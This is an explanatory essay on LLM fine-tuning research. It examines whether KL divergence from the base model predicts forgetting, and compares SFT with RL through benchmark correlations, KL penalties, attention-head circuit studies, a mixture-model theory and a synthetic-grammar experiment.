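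They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several variants meant to reduce forgetting. One trains the model on its own rephrasings of the documents, another gives less weight to tokens that are very unlikely under the model, a third adds a KL penalty, and a fourth, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, they correlated the average KL per token on the training data with the drop in performance on IFEval and on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Averaging per token controls for answer length.

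Each correlation rests on six tuned models. The intervals below come from the standard Fisher approximation, which is rough for so few points.

| Model, documents | IFEval: r (95% interval) | MATH: r (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | +0.22 (−0.72 to +0.88) | +0.54 (−0.48 to +0.94) |
| Qwen, news | +0.51 (−0.51 to +0.93) | +0.50 (−0.52 to +0.93) |
| Llama, biomedical | −0.54 (−0.94 to +0.48) | +0.39 (−0.62 to +0.91) |
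| Qwen, biomedical | −0.55 (−0.94 to +0.47) | −0.40 (−0.91 to +0.61) |

All eight intervals include zero, so none of these results establishes a relation in either direction. They don't show, for example, that a larger KL protects old skills when a model trains on biomedical text. Padmanabhan and colleagues say that the small samples limit the analysis.

The results count against a relation as strong as the original one. The original R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. Three of the four biomedical intervals end well below that, but all four news intervals include it. The IFEval and MATH columns use the same tuned models, so the eight intervals aren't eight separate tests.

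With only six points, one unusual run can determine the sign of the correlation. On the biomedical documents, ordinary fine-tuning left Llama's IFEval score unchanged at 85.25, while training on the model's own rephrasings lowered it to 75.30. Learning text in the model's own words should require only a small change in its output distribution. If the rephrasing run had a low KL, it alone could explain much of the negative correlation. The published results include the correlations but not the underlying KL values, so readers can't check this.

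The rephrasing result also resembles the Self-SFT result. In both, the base model wrote the training text, and the tuned model often forgot as much as it did when trained on outside text. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed low KL and low forgetting to training on the model's own answers, but their method sampled fresh answers throughout training. *Retaining by Doing* finds that SFT also forgets little if the model writes new answers at the start of each pass over the data, while a fixed set written before training isn't enough.

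### The same KL, very different losses

KL on the training data also cannot predict which skills fine-tuning will harm, a limit hidden by averaging forgetting over several benchmarks. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the news passages, its score fell by 25.4 points in maths, 14.9 on IFEval and 9.2 in programming, but rose by 0.9 on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. All four changes occurred in the same tuned model, which has only one KL value on the training data.

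Gains from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, were a better predictor of the losses from fine-tuning. Padmanabhan and colleagues looked up how much each of seven benchmark scores had risen during post-training and compared these gains with the later losses. The correlation across benchmarks was 0.83 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.98 for Llama3.1-8B, 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning moves a post-trained model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

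Part of this pattern could come from the tests. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, offers four options each, so a model that scores 30 percent is only about five points above chance. A benchmark with scores this low will show neither a big gain from post-training nor a big loss afterwards. Low scores can't explain every case, though. Post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the reasoning benchmark BBH from 56.5 to 47.4, and fine-tuning on unrelated news raised it to 53.9, as one would expect if the model were returning to its earlier behaviour.

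Task similarity doesn't fully explain which benchmarks get worse either. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths, science, tool use or programming with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. They estimated how different each benchmark's questions were from the training questions. Scores mostly rose on very similar and very different benchmarks, and fell most on those in between. After maths training, one model gained 23.7 points on the AIME mathematics competition and 1.5 on a tool-use test, but lost 4.2 on the GPQA science test and 7.1 on logic puzzles. A predictor that used only KL would give the same forecast for all four.

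### Holding KL down with a penalty

A KL penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the tuned model's outputs move away from the base model's. If a larger KL causes forgetting, a penalty that lowers KL should reduce forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues used a fairly strong penalty, with a weight of 0.1, and got uneven results.

On the news passages, the penalty nearly stopped forgetting in Qwen-2.5-3B. Its maths score was 37.2 before training, 36.2 after training with the penalty, and 23.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model also learned less with the penalty, scoring 37.4 on questions about the news, compared with 44.6 without it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the penalty barely helped maths, which fell from 49.9 to 27.6 with it and to 24.5 without it. Llama's IFEval score was 64.9 with the penalty and 68.1 without it.

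These failures would be strong evidence against KL as a cause of forgetting if the penalty had greatly reduced KL. Without the KL values, it is just as possible that the effect of the training text outweighed the penalty and KL stayed high. A proper test would report KL and old-task scores for several penalty strengths, at equal performance on the new task.

Padmanabhan and colleagues had more success when they made a KL divergence the whole training objective. In their method, DiSC, a frozen copy of the base model is given the start of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained predicts the same sentence without the start, and learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities. At the highest learning rate they plotted for Qwen-2.5-7B, DiSC lost 8.4 points on IFEval, while ordinary fine-tuning lost 14.9 and learned less of the news. However, DiSC minimises the KL between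 predictions made from different prompts, so we can't tell from this result whether the KL between the base and tuned models on the same prompts was low.

The KL penalty makes less difference in RL. *Retaining by Doing* compares GRPO with a penalty of 0.05 and without one, and finds a similar balance of learning and forgetting in most cases. The exception is the Llama models trained on IFEval. The KL account predicts that the penalty will change little if RL stays close to the base model anyway, so this result fits the account but is a weak test of it.

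### Losses on the task in training

So far, forgetting has meant losses on old tasks. RL can also make a model worse at some of the very prompts it is training on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, followed the success rate on individual prompts through long GRPO runs with no KL penalty. For each prompt they recorded two quantities:

attained gain = best success rate so far − success rate at the start

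unrecovered loss = best success rate so far − success rate now

The overall improvement is the average gain minus the average loss. For Qwen3-8B-Base on competition maths, accuracy on held-out problems rose by 10.7 points, which combines a gain of 28.2 points with a loss of 17.5. The model had been far better at many of these problems at some earlier stage than it was at the end.

Shen and colleagues report substantial forgetting on the training prompts too. Their clearest case is a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. Qwen2.5-3B stopped producing correct answers to puzzles it had solved earlier. Once every sampled answer to a puzzle was wrong, GRPO could no longer learn from it. The share of training prompts that still gave a training signal fell to zero, and the final model solved 31.8 percent of test puzzles. With replay, which mixes earlier correct answers back into training, it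 solved 58.6 percent.

New-task KL can't distinguish these losses from learning. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the forward KL is 0.83 nats whether the success rate on a prompt rises from 0.2 to 0.8 or falls from 0.8 to 0.2. A skill that the model gains and then loses during fine-tuning is even harder to detect. If the success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and then drops back to 0.2, the KL from the base model may return to zero.

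A KL penalty also cannot protect a skill that the model acquired during the run, because it pulls the model towards the base model. In Shen and colleagues' maths experiments, a penalty reduced both the losses and the gains, and at high learning rates it did not reliably prevent training from collapsing. Replay did better in both respects. The penalty worked better in programming, where the base model, given 64 attempts, could already solve almost every problem it would solve at any point in training. Staying close to the base model therefore preserved most of the abilities that could be lost.

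### KL as a stand-in for forgetting

Despite these mixed results, later work has begun to use KL in place of a test for forgetting. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed training a model on groups of answers from experts, a stronger model and the model itself. They measured the average KL between the tuned and base models on the training data and treated it as a proxy for drift "and hence forgetting". KL was highest for SFT and much lower for GRPO and GFT.

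Gan and colleagues also tested some older skills. After maths training, SFT lost 4.1 and 7.6 points on two sets of arithmetic word problems and 6.0 on the science part of MMLU. GFT's scores changed by −0.3, −1.7 and +2.9 points, and GRPO's by −1.5, +1.8 and −1.6. This broadly matches the KL curves, which again separate SFT from the methods that use rewards. But the KL curves come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and these scores from LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, so they don't report both KL and old-task scores for any one model.

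A simple calculation shows how much such a proxy can bear. If KL and forgetting follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then of two runs picked at random, the one with the lower KL also forgets less with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Ranking two methods by KL alone gives the correct order about 82 percent of the time for r = 0.84, and about 67 percent for r = 0.52. The 18 runs suggest that the ranking is more reliable when one method is RL and the other SFT, and perhaps no better than chance when both are similar kinds of SFT.

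Wang and colleagues rely on the relation more heavily, because it is a premise in their explanation of why SDPO forgets. They first prove a result about KL. Let z be the base model's success rate on a prompt, p⁺ and p⁻ its distributions over correct and incorrect answers, and b⁺ and b⁻ the same distributions for the distilled model. Among all models with the distilled model's success rate, one has the lowest forward KL from the base model, and the distilled model exceeds it by

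z KL(p⁺ || b⁺) + (1 − z) KL(p⁻ || b⁻).

Under the formula, changing the model's preferences among equally good answers adds to the KL divergence. In the earlier digit example, two policies were right 99 percent of the time, but one gave nearly all its probability to the label 0. Its forward KL was 2.51 nats, compared with 0.78 for the other policy, and the formula gives the difference of 1.73. A copy of the model that has seen a worked solution will tend to prefer one particular line of reasoning, so learning from it adds to the KL divergence in the same way.

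The proof does not cover old tasks, so Wang and colleagues link it to forgetting by assuming a "KL-forgetting law". Under this law, if two models succeed equally on the new task, the one with the larger forward KL always forgets more, by at least an amount that grows with the difference in KL. This is much stronger than a correlation because it allows no exceptions. The model that swapped "Yes" for "yes" would violate the law wherever either spelling counts as correct, since its KL rises by 1.76 nats while it loses no skill. The reversed SFT runs in *Retaining by Doing* are also evidence against the law, although they don't strictly contradict it because they were not matched for success on the new task.

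SDPO did forget more than GRPO in the experiments. After training on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn, one SDPO model scored 9.9 percent on tool use, down from 48.9 percent before any training, while GRPO finished above the base model in every category. But the learning rate listed for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is ten times as high for SDPO as for GRPO. That difference alone could increase forgetting, so we can't conclude from the scores that the extra KL identified by the theorem caused the gap.

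## Do a model's circuits follow its KL divergence?

Benchmark scores and KL both describe a model's outputs, so testing whether KL also tracks internal damage requires measuring it alongside the circuits of the same tuned models. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues did this in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They report that an RL model had a larger KL from the base model than an SFT model did, yet kept more of the base model's circuit and more of its old skills. Using KL to predict internal damage would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

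The experiment closely resembles one by Shenfeld and colleagues. It uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, science questions from SciKnowEval and the same six benchmarks for old skills. The RL method is Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, again without a KL penalty. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, the researchers started RL training from the SFT model instead of the base model, which affects how to read every result.

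### Finding a circuit with a mask

The search for a circuit starts from a triplet: an original question, a counterfactual question that differs in one respect, and the correct answer to the counterfactual. The counterfactuals swap the answer key, the molecule or the type of task. In a made-up example of an answer-key swap, the original question lists the right molecule as option B and the counterfactual lists it as option C, so the answer in the triplet is C.

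The model reads both questions, and the researchers record what each attention head outputs. They then run the original question again, but overwrite some heads' outputs with those from the counterfactual. If this changes the answer from B to C, the overwritten heads carry the information that decides the answer. To find a suitable set of heads, the researchers give each head h a mask value mₕ between 0 and 1 and blend its two outputs:

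blended output = (1 − mₕ) × output on the original + mₕ × output on the counterfactual.

They leave the model's weights alone and adjust only the mask values, so as to minimise

−log P(target answer) + λ Σ mₕ.

The first term falls as the target answer becomes more likely. The second adds a penalty of λ for each head in use, which favours small circuits. The search gradually pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, and the heads whose values end up at 1 make up the circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues ran this search separately on the base, SFT and RL models and compared the three sets of heads.

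### Overlap with the base circuit, and overlap by chance

The model has 36 layers with 16 attention heads each, or 576 heads in total. The base model's circuit contained 297 of them (51.6 percent). The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads, and the RL model's had about 296. The SFT circuit included 52 percent of the base circuit's heads, and the RL circuit included 68 percent.

Circuits this large overlap a good deal even if they are unrelated. A random draw of 265 heads from 576 should include about 46 percent of the heads in any other set, and a random draw of 296 should include about 51 percent.

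| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of base heads expected by chance | 46% | 51% |
| Share of base heads found | 52% | 68% |
| Base heads beyond chance | about 18 | about 49 |

The standard deviation of a random overlap is about six heads, so the SFT circuit's overlap with the base circuit is about three standard deviations above chance and the RL circuit's is about eight. The RL circuit is clearly related to the base circuit, while the SFT circuit resembles it only slightly more than a random set of the same size would. But about a third of the 16-point gap between the two methods would appear by chance, because the RL circuit is larger. The calculation also treats all heads as interchangeable. If chemistry circuits tend to lie in certain layers, unrelated circuits would overlap more than the calculation assumes, and less of the observed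 overlap would count as preservation.

The difference in size may be a side effect of the search. A head stays in the circuit only if it lowers −log P(target answer) by more than the penalty λ. If 265 heads bring the target answer to a probability of 0.99, all the remaining heads together can lower −log P by only 0.01, so the search will drop them. A model that is more confident about chemistry answers could therefore have a smaller measured circuit without having lost anything. Rojas Nunez and colleagues instead interpret the smaller circuit as SFT compressing the task into fewer, more specialised heads. Their tests on single heads give this some support. The SFT model had a cluster of heads that were both necessary for the answer and able to recover much of it alone, while the RL model's heads looked more like the base model's.

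The researchers also followed the training runs that produced their highest new-task scores, above 65 percent. The SFT model's circuit contained 63.5 percent of the base heads after one pass over the data and 59.0 percent after two. The RL model's circuit contained 69.8 percent after one pass and 72.5 percent after two. The researchers suggest that continued RL can restore parts of the circuit that training had disrupted. But the increase is only about eight heads, and their measure of how strongly the circuit influences the answer when the answer key changes fell from 15.8 to 10.6 for RL. It also fell for SFT, from 10.4 to 6.3.

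### Why high faithfulness doesn't show survival

Each circuit's faithfulness score compares the circuit's performance with that of the whole model:

faithfulness = performance of the circuit alone / performance of the full model.

The scores were 1.02 for the base model, 1.04 for SFT and 1.12 for RL. A score near 1 means that the circuit accounts for the model's behaviour on the tested task. But the researchers searched for a circuit in each model separately, so a tuned model could also score 1 if its circuit shared no heads with the base model's.

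A circuit's faithfulness can be high even when the model performs the task badly, because the circuit only has to match the full model. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits for five mathematical tasks during fine-tuning. On most tasks, faithfulness exceeded 80 percent before fine-tuning and at every checkpoint, despite large differences in performance.

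The RL model's score of 1.12 is no better as a sign of preservation, although Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe RL as maintaining "stronger functional faithfulness". The score means that the circuit alone performs 12 percent better than the full model, so the heads outside it were lowering performance. To test whether an old skill's circuit survived, researchers would need to identify that circuit in the base model, switch off everything outside it in the tuned model, and check whether the tuned model could still perform the skill.

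### Would two searches on the same model agree?

Comparing circuits before and after training makes sense only if a second search on the base model would find mostly the same heads. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report repeating the search. Their two figures for the SFT model, 52 percent overall and 59 percent in the high-score run, differ by seven points, which is almost half the gap between SFT and RL.

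*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar search ten times on each of four Llama models. It fitted a gate to each head that could reduce the head's output to zero, then looked for heads that stayed on even when the training objective favoured switching heads off. On syntax questions, each run classed about a quarter of heads as helpful on average, but fewer than 2 percent were helpful in all ten runs and around 70 percent were helpful in at least one. Results for maths varied less between runs, with about a quarter of heads helpful in every run and about three quarters in at least one.

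The maths circuits are a useful comparison because they contained 53 percent of heads on average, almost the same share as Qwen's base circuit. We can bound the overlap between two runs of the search using the shares of heads that were helpful in all runs, in any run and on average. Two maths runs on the same model should share about 74 to 90 percent of their heads, and two syntax runs about 32 to 73 percent.

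The RL model's 68 percent is just below the maths range, so much of the apparent loss under RL could be noise in the search. The SFT model's 52 percent is far enough below that range to suggest a real change. But the comparison figures come from other models, other tasks and a different kind of mask. Chemistry circuits in Qwen might be as unstable as the syntax circuits in Llama, in which case even 52 percent would not indicate a real change. Repeating the search on the base model with new random seeds would settle this and take little compute.

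Other search methods have the same problem. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the whole search on a hundred resampled sets of examples. They found that small changes in data or settings could produce very different circuits, and they recommend that researchers report a circuit's stability along with the circuit.

Two searches may find different circuits because the model has several ways to do the same thing. Suppose two heads carry the same information and either is enough. A search that penalizes every head it keeps will keep one and drop the other, and a tiny change in the data could reverse the choice. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found such differences in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* when they searched for the connections that let models copy a word from earlier in a sequence. In a model with 1.4 billion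 weights, two searches under the same condition had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.385, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Yet the circuits did the same job. In all but the smallest of the five models, a core of connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

Their tests could also detect circuits that work differently. When the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function. A comparable transfer test between Qwen's base and tuned models would be much more informative than counting shared heads. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices that go into a circuit search and found circuits that were functionally uncorrelated. Different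 circuits are therefore not always interchangeable versions of one mechanism, which is a reason not to assume the outcome of that test.

### The circuit for which task?

The masks in the Qwen study come from chemistry questions, so the "base circuit" is the set of heads that the base model used for chemistry, the new task. It may not include the heads used for common sense, programming or the other old skills that the researchers tested for forgetting. Some change in the new task's circuit might also reflect successful learning.

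The researchers' definition of a vulnerable head doesn't solve this. They count a head as vulnerable if its mask value is lower in the SFT model than in the RL model by more than a set margin. A head that the base model never used, but that the RL model learned to use for chemistry, would meet this definition even though SFT had removed nothing.

Fine-tuning also did not specifically affect the heads that mattered most. The correlation between a head's necessity and the change in its mask value was −0.125 under SFT, which was not statistically significant, and 0.022 under RL. A count of retained heads weights every head equally, regardless of how much the model depended on it. The count can therefore fall without much loss of function, or stay high even though a few essential heads have been lost.

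Unequal learning may also explain part of the gap. SFT learned the new task faster, and the two methods kept similar shares of the base circuit at low scores. The shares differed among high-scoring runs, but that group includes every run above 65 percent, so two runs in it could have learned quite different amounts.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) checks an old skill more directly by tracking the induction circuit, a small set of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, these heads help the model predict B after the next A. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights learned this skill from one collection of web text, then continued training on another. The circuit survived, with the same five heads forming it at the end of both stages and their specialisation staying roughly constant. However, the two collections were similar, so the result provides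 little evidence about fine-tuning on a narrow task.

### Circuits in other fine-tuned models

Earlier work was more reassuring about SFT than the Qwen study is. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where as a text describes changes. According to *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning in that study strengthened the existing circuit instead of replacing it. The same paper reports that in the 2025 study of mathematical tasks, the important components stayed the same while the connections between them changed.

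Pandere and colleagues added three comparisons of their own between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, including one for Qwen-2.5-3B. They looked for the attention heads that determine whether a model's answer follows a false statement in the prompt or the fact stored in its weights. In their main test, a single sentence contradicted one of these stored facts, such as the sport a footballer plays. The pretrained Qwen model followed the false statement 64.5 percent of the time, and the tuned model 22.0 percent.

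Despite this large change in behaviour, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after tuning in every pair. Two random sets of ten heads from the 576 would share 0.17 heads on average. Because the sets are so small, this high overlap is much stronger evidence of preservation than a 68 percent overlap between circuits that each contain half the model. When Pandere and colleagues suppressed or amplified the important heads to check that they mattered, the answers moved in the predicted direction in all 36 tests. Disabling random heads in the later layers had almost no effect.

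Chen, Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026). They tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B throughout SFT and report drastic shifts in the attention components, even for tasks the models had already mastered. The MLP components, which process each position in the text separately and make up most of the weights, were much more stable. The Qwen study looked only at attention heads, which by this account change most, and left out the MLPs, which may hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

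The disagreement comes partly from what the two groups measured. Chen and colleagues define circuit distance as

the sum, over all connections, of | causal effect before training − causal effect after training |.

If training doubled the effect of every connection, this distance would be large even though the model still used the same circuit in the same proportions. Pandere and colleagues would classify that as the same heads at a higher gain. Higher gain doesn't explain everything, since Chen and colleagues also report that many critical components were replaced outright. Noise may account for some of the rest. When they searched for circuits in the same model using two random fifths of the data, the attention circuits agreed less well than the MLP circuits, so attention circuits would appear to change more even if training had changed both equally.

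Comparisons of SFT with RL also differ on whether SFT makes a circuit larger or smaller. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematical reasoning and mapped its circuits every 100 steps. SFT added many heads to the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end. GRPO added fewer, and they joined and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated. In the study by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, SFT made the circuit smaller, but in both studies RL changed Qwen's circuits less than SFT did.

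RL had a larger effect on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When Park and colleagues trained it with GRPO, many new heads joined the circuit after step 500, in a pattern closer to SFT. They suggest this was because Llama was weaker at maths and had more to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) also found systematic internal changes after PPO and GRPO, two forms of RL, but weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

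Park and colleagues' circuit comparisons need some caution because the prompts differed between models. For the base model, the normal input was its own style of answer and the altered input was the reasoning model's style. For the reasoning model, they reversed these roles. Some of the "new" heads may therefore reflect the change of text rather than the training. Disabling about ten of the heads that SFT had added sharply reduced benchmark scores, often nearly to zero, so at least some of them had become important. But disabling heads can also break a small model's unrelated abilities. In a distilled model of similar size, disabling heads associated with trivia questions reduced every maths and science score to zero.

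### Which KL did the study measure?

The Qwen study claims in one passage that the RL model had the larger KL. The text gives no KL value for either model and no old-task benchmark scores, and the figures show only circuits and single heads. Readers can't tell whether the RL model's KL was one percent larger or ten times as large, or how much more of the old skills it retained.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also define KL on old-task prompts, so a reversal doesn't contradict the relation Shenfeld and colleagues found for new-task KL. The RL model could have had the smaller KL on science questions.

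A model with a larger KL on the old task can still score better on that task. Suppose the base model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.6 and a wrong answer 0.4. One tuned model raises the right answer to 0.9, and another lowers it to 0.45. The first has a forward KL of 0.31 nats and the second only 0.05, but the second gives the wrong answer the higher probability. If RL raised the probability of answers that were already the most likely, this alone could produce the reported combination of a larger KL and better retention.

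Because RL started from the SFT model, the RL model's larger KL may simply reflect its extra round of training. It is also unclear whether RL preserved the base circuit or rebuilt it. If the SFT model had already lost heads that later appear in the RL circuit, RL restored them, and SFT may have left the underlying mechanism mostly intact. However, the curves for the high-score runs start both methods at 100 percent of the base circuit, as they would if both runs had begun from the base model. A cleaner comparison would train both models from the base model until they reached the same new-task score.

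Even without these problems, the comparison includes only two tuned models. If KL tracked circuit damage as closely as it tracked forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, it would still put about 18 percent of randomly chosen pairs in the wrong order. A single reversal therefore can't show that KL is a poor guide to circuits in general. The comparison also uses KL from one set of tasks and circuits from another. KL on common sense and programming prompts might perfectly track damage to the circuits for those skills and still have little to do with damage to the heads used to answer chemistry questions.

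Work on other models gives better evidence that a model's circuits don't always follow its KL. Pandere and colleagues compared answers, not KL, but the rate at which Qwen followed false statements fell from 64.5 to 22.0 percent, so its outputs on those prompts changed considerably. The most important heads stayed the same. A large KL can therefore occur when a model uses the same heads at different strengths.

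Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for the reverse case. Their training objective includes a second term that rewards the tuned model for reproducing the starting model's answers on old-task prompts. When those answers are sampled from the starting model, as in their definition, the term equals the forward KL on those prompts plus a constant. It therefore acts as an old-task KL penalty, but the circuits for the new task still changed, and changed more as the old-task data became broader. So keeping outputs stable on some prompts doesn't keep a model's circuits from changing on others. The circuits for the old tasks, which the penalty was meant to protect, may have changed much less.

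A circuit can change strength or move to other components and still work, so neither result shows that KL missed the loss of an old skill. Controlling which attention heads can change comes closer to testing whether circuits matter for forgetting. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigned different heads to different tasks and found that this reduced forgetting when small language models learned the tasks one after another with RL. But training only some of the heads on each task may also limit how far the model's outputs can move, so the benefit could come from protecting the old circuits, a lower KL, or both.

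## Why can outputs change sharply while old representations survive?

A model can stop using a skill without losing it. Suppose a base model writes half its outputs in English and half in French, and fine-tuning on English text cuts the French share to 1 percent. The outputs have changed a lot, but the rare French sentences may be as good as before. The KL divergence between the two models combines the change in how often they write French with any change in the French itself.

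### Disuse and damage in one number

When every output shows which skill produced it, as a sentence shows its language, forward KL splits exactly into these parts. If the base model writes French with probability a and the tuned model with probability b, then

forward KL = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ) + a KL(French) + (1 − a) KL(English).

The two logarithms depend only on how often each model uses each language. KL(French) compares the models' distributions over French outputs alone, and KL(English) does the same for English.

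In the example, a is 0.5 and b is 0.01. If the quality of both languages stays the same, forward KL is 0.5 ln 50 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61 nats. Suppose another tuned model still writes French half the time, but its French differs from the base model's by 3.23 nats. Its forward KL is half of 3.23, which is also about 1.61. We therefore can't use the total alone to distinguish a model that has stopped using its French from one that now garbles it.

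Reverse KL has the same form, but it weights the difference within each language by how often the tuned model uses that language. For the model that writes French 1 percent of the time, reverse KL is 0.64 nats. If that model's French also diverges from the base model's by 3.23 nats in both directions, reverse KL rises only to 0.67, while forward KL doubles to 3.23. The reverse KL penalty common in RL therefore does little to protect the quality of a skill that the model has nearly stopped using.

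### Lost weight and drift in a simple theory

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves this split and builds a theory of forgetting on it. In its model, outputs are points in space, and the old and new skills each draw them from a bell curve. The two curves have the same shape but different centres. The learner is a mixture of two such curves and places a share β of its outputs on the old one.

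They define two kinds of forgetting. Mass forgetting means that the training objective is lowest at β = 0, so training gives the old curve no weight even though that curve is already correct. Old-component drift means that training moves the old curve away from its correct position.

They represent SFT as minimising KL(new data || learner), with data that contain only the new skill. If the curves don't overlap, this equals

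ln( 1/(1 − β) ) + KL(new data || learner's new curve).

The logarithm grows with β, so training pushes β towards zero. Training provably does the same when the curves overlap. The formula doesn't include the old curve's position, so without overlap SFT leaves that curve in place and causes only disuse.

The push also weakens as β falls. When the curves are far apart, β shrinks in the equations at a rate of about β²(1 − β). Falling from 1 percent to 0.1 percent therefore takes about nine times as long as falling from 50 percent to 1 percent, and β never quite reaches zero.

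They represent RL as minimising KL(learner || target), where the target is a mixture that still includes the old skill. The best β is now the old skill's share of the target. The only push on a correct old curve comes from points that could belong to either curve. The average probability with which the learner attributes an old point to the new curve is at most

½ √( (1 − β)/β ) exp(−δ²/8),

where δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. With β at one half, this bound is 6.8 percent for δ = 4 and 0.017 percent for δ = 8.

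SFT and RL differ partly because the analysis assumes that the RL target includes the old skill and the SFT data don't. If a fraction λ of the SFT examples come from the old skill, SFT keeps exactly that fraction. RL can also lose its protection against forgetting, as Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show in their analysis of TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem. Without a KL penalty, its objective moves all the weight to whichever curve has the higher reward. The penalty has to exceed a threshold to prevent this when the curves overlap.

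Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models using RL without a KL penalty, and the models still forgot little, so this theory doesn't explain their results. This may be partly because the theory doesn't include prompts. A real model can change how it answers maths prompts without lowering the probability of its existing answers to programming prompts.

*Retaining by Doing* introduced the two-curve model, and in its simulations, giving the new skill its own curve affected forgetting more than the choice of objective did. The researchers trained each learner until its overlap with the new skill's distribution had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then measured how much overlap with the old distribution it had lost. A learner with one curve lost 0.64 under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the RL objective. A learner with two curves lost 0.12 with SFT and almost nothing with RL.

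A neural network keeps its skills in shared weights, not in separate curves, so it takes experiments to find out whether an unused skill stays intact.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues studied this in an artificial language whose hidden structure they knew completely. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens the model reads.

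Each level has 24 possible symbols, and each symbol has six rules, which are interchangeable ways to write it as a pair, like synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the whole tree. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token in these sequences. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training the model on sequences from the remaining grammar, which allows about 344 million of them. During this fine-tuning, the model only has to stop using half of the old rules and doesn't have to learn any new ones.

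The measure of generation is how often the model uses a deleted rule, counted by working out the tree behind each sequence it writes. The rate starts at one half.

To measure representations, they took a sequence and replaced one rule with a deleted synonym. This changes neither the symbol above that point nor the correct last token. A model that still treats the two versions as synonyms should therefore have nearly the same activations for both just before the last token. Their score is close to 1 when the activations match. To see what score a failure would give, they also replaced the symbol itself with a different one, which gives a lower score.

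They checked this by fitting a linear classifier to predict the hidden symbol from the activations, using only sequences with kept rules, and then testing it on sequences with deleted rules. High accuracy means that the model still encodes the symbol in the same way for both kinds of sequences.

Their third kind of test measured how well the model predicted the last token in three families of sequences. Each tree has 15 places where a rule applies, and four of them lie directly above the last token.

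| Test family | Four rules above the last token | Other eleven rules | Prediction error during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Kept | Fell towards the lowest possible value |
| Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Rose early and kept rising |
| Deleted in context | Kept | Deleted | Stayed near the lowest possible value, then rose much later |

In the "deleted in context" family, the model must interpret deleted rules in the earlier text to predict the last token, but it never has to produce a deleted rule itself.

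Generation of deleted rules fell almost to zero at every level. The representation score stayed close to 1 throughout this drop and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps. The error on the "deleted in context" family began to rise at about the same time, so the late change in activations came with a real loss of ability.

The model stopped using deleted rules at the bottom level first and the top level last, while the representations of different levels began to deteriorate at similar times. The time the model took to stop using a level's deleted rules grew as the number of kept rules raised to half the level number. With three kept rules, the top level takes about 5.2 times as long as the bottom one.

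In another experiment, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence from the original grammar to complete. Even when that half contained deleted rules, the model usually used kept rules to write a second half that fitted. It could still read the old synonyms, though it no longer wrote them. Much later in fine-tuning, it began to write second halves that didn't fit, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

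### Steady pushes and accumulated noise

The model's outputs change quickly because the fine-tuning data never contain a deleted rule, so every batch pushes the model to make those rules less likely. But the data give the model no reason to keep or destroy its ability to interpret them. Luo and colleagues propose that the average gradient does not affect this ability, and that random differences between batches slowly degrade it.

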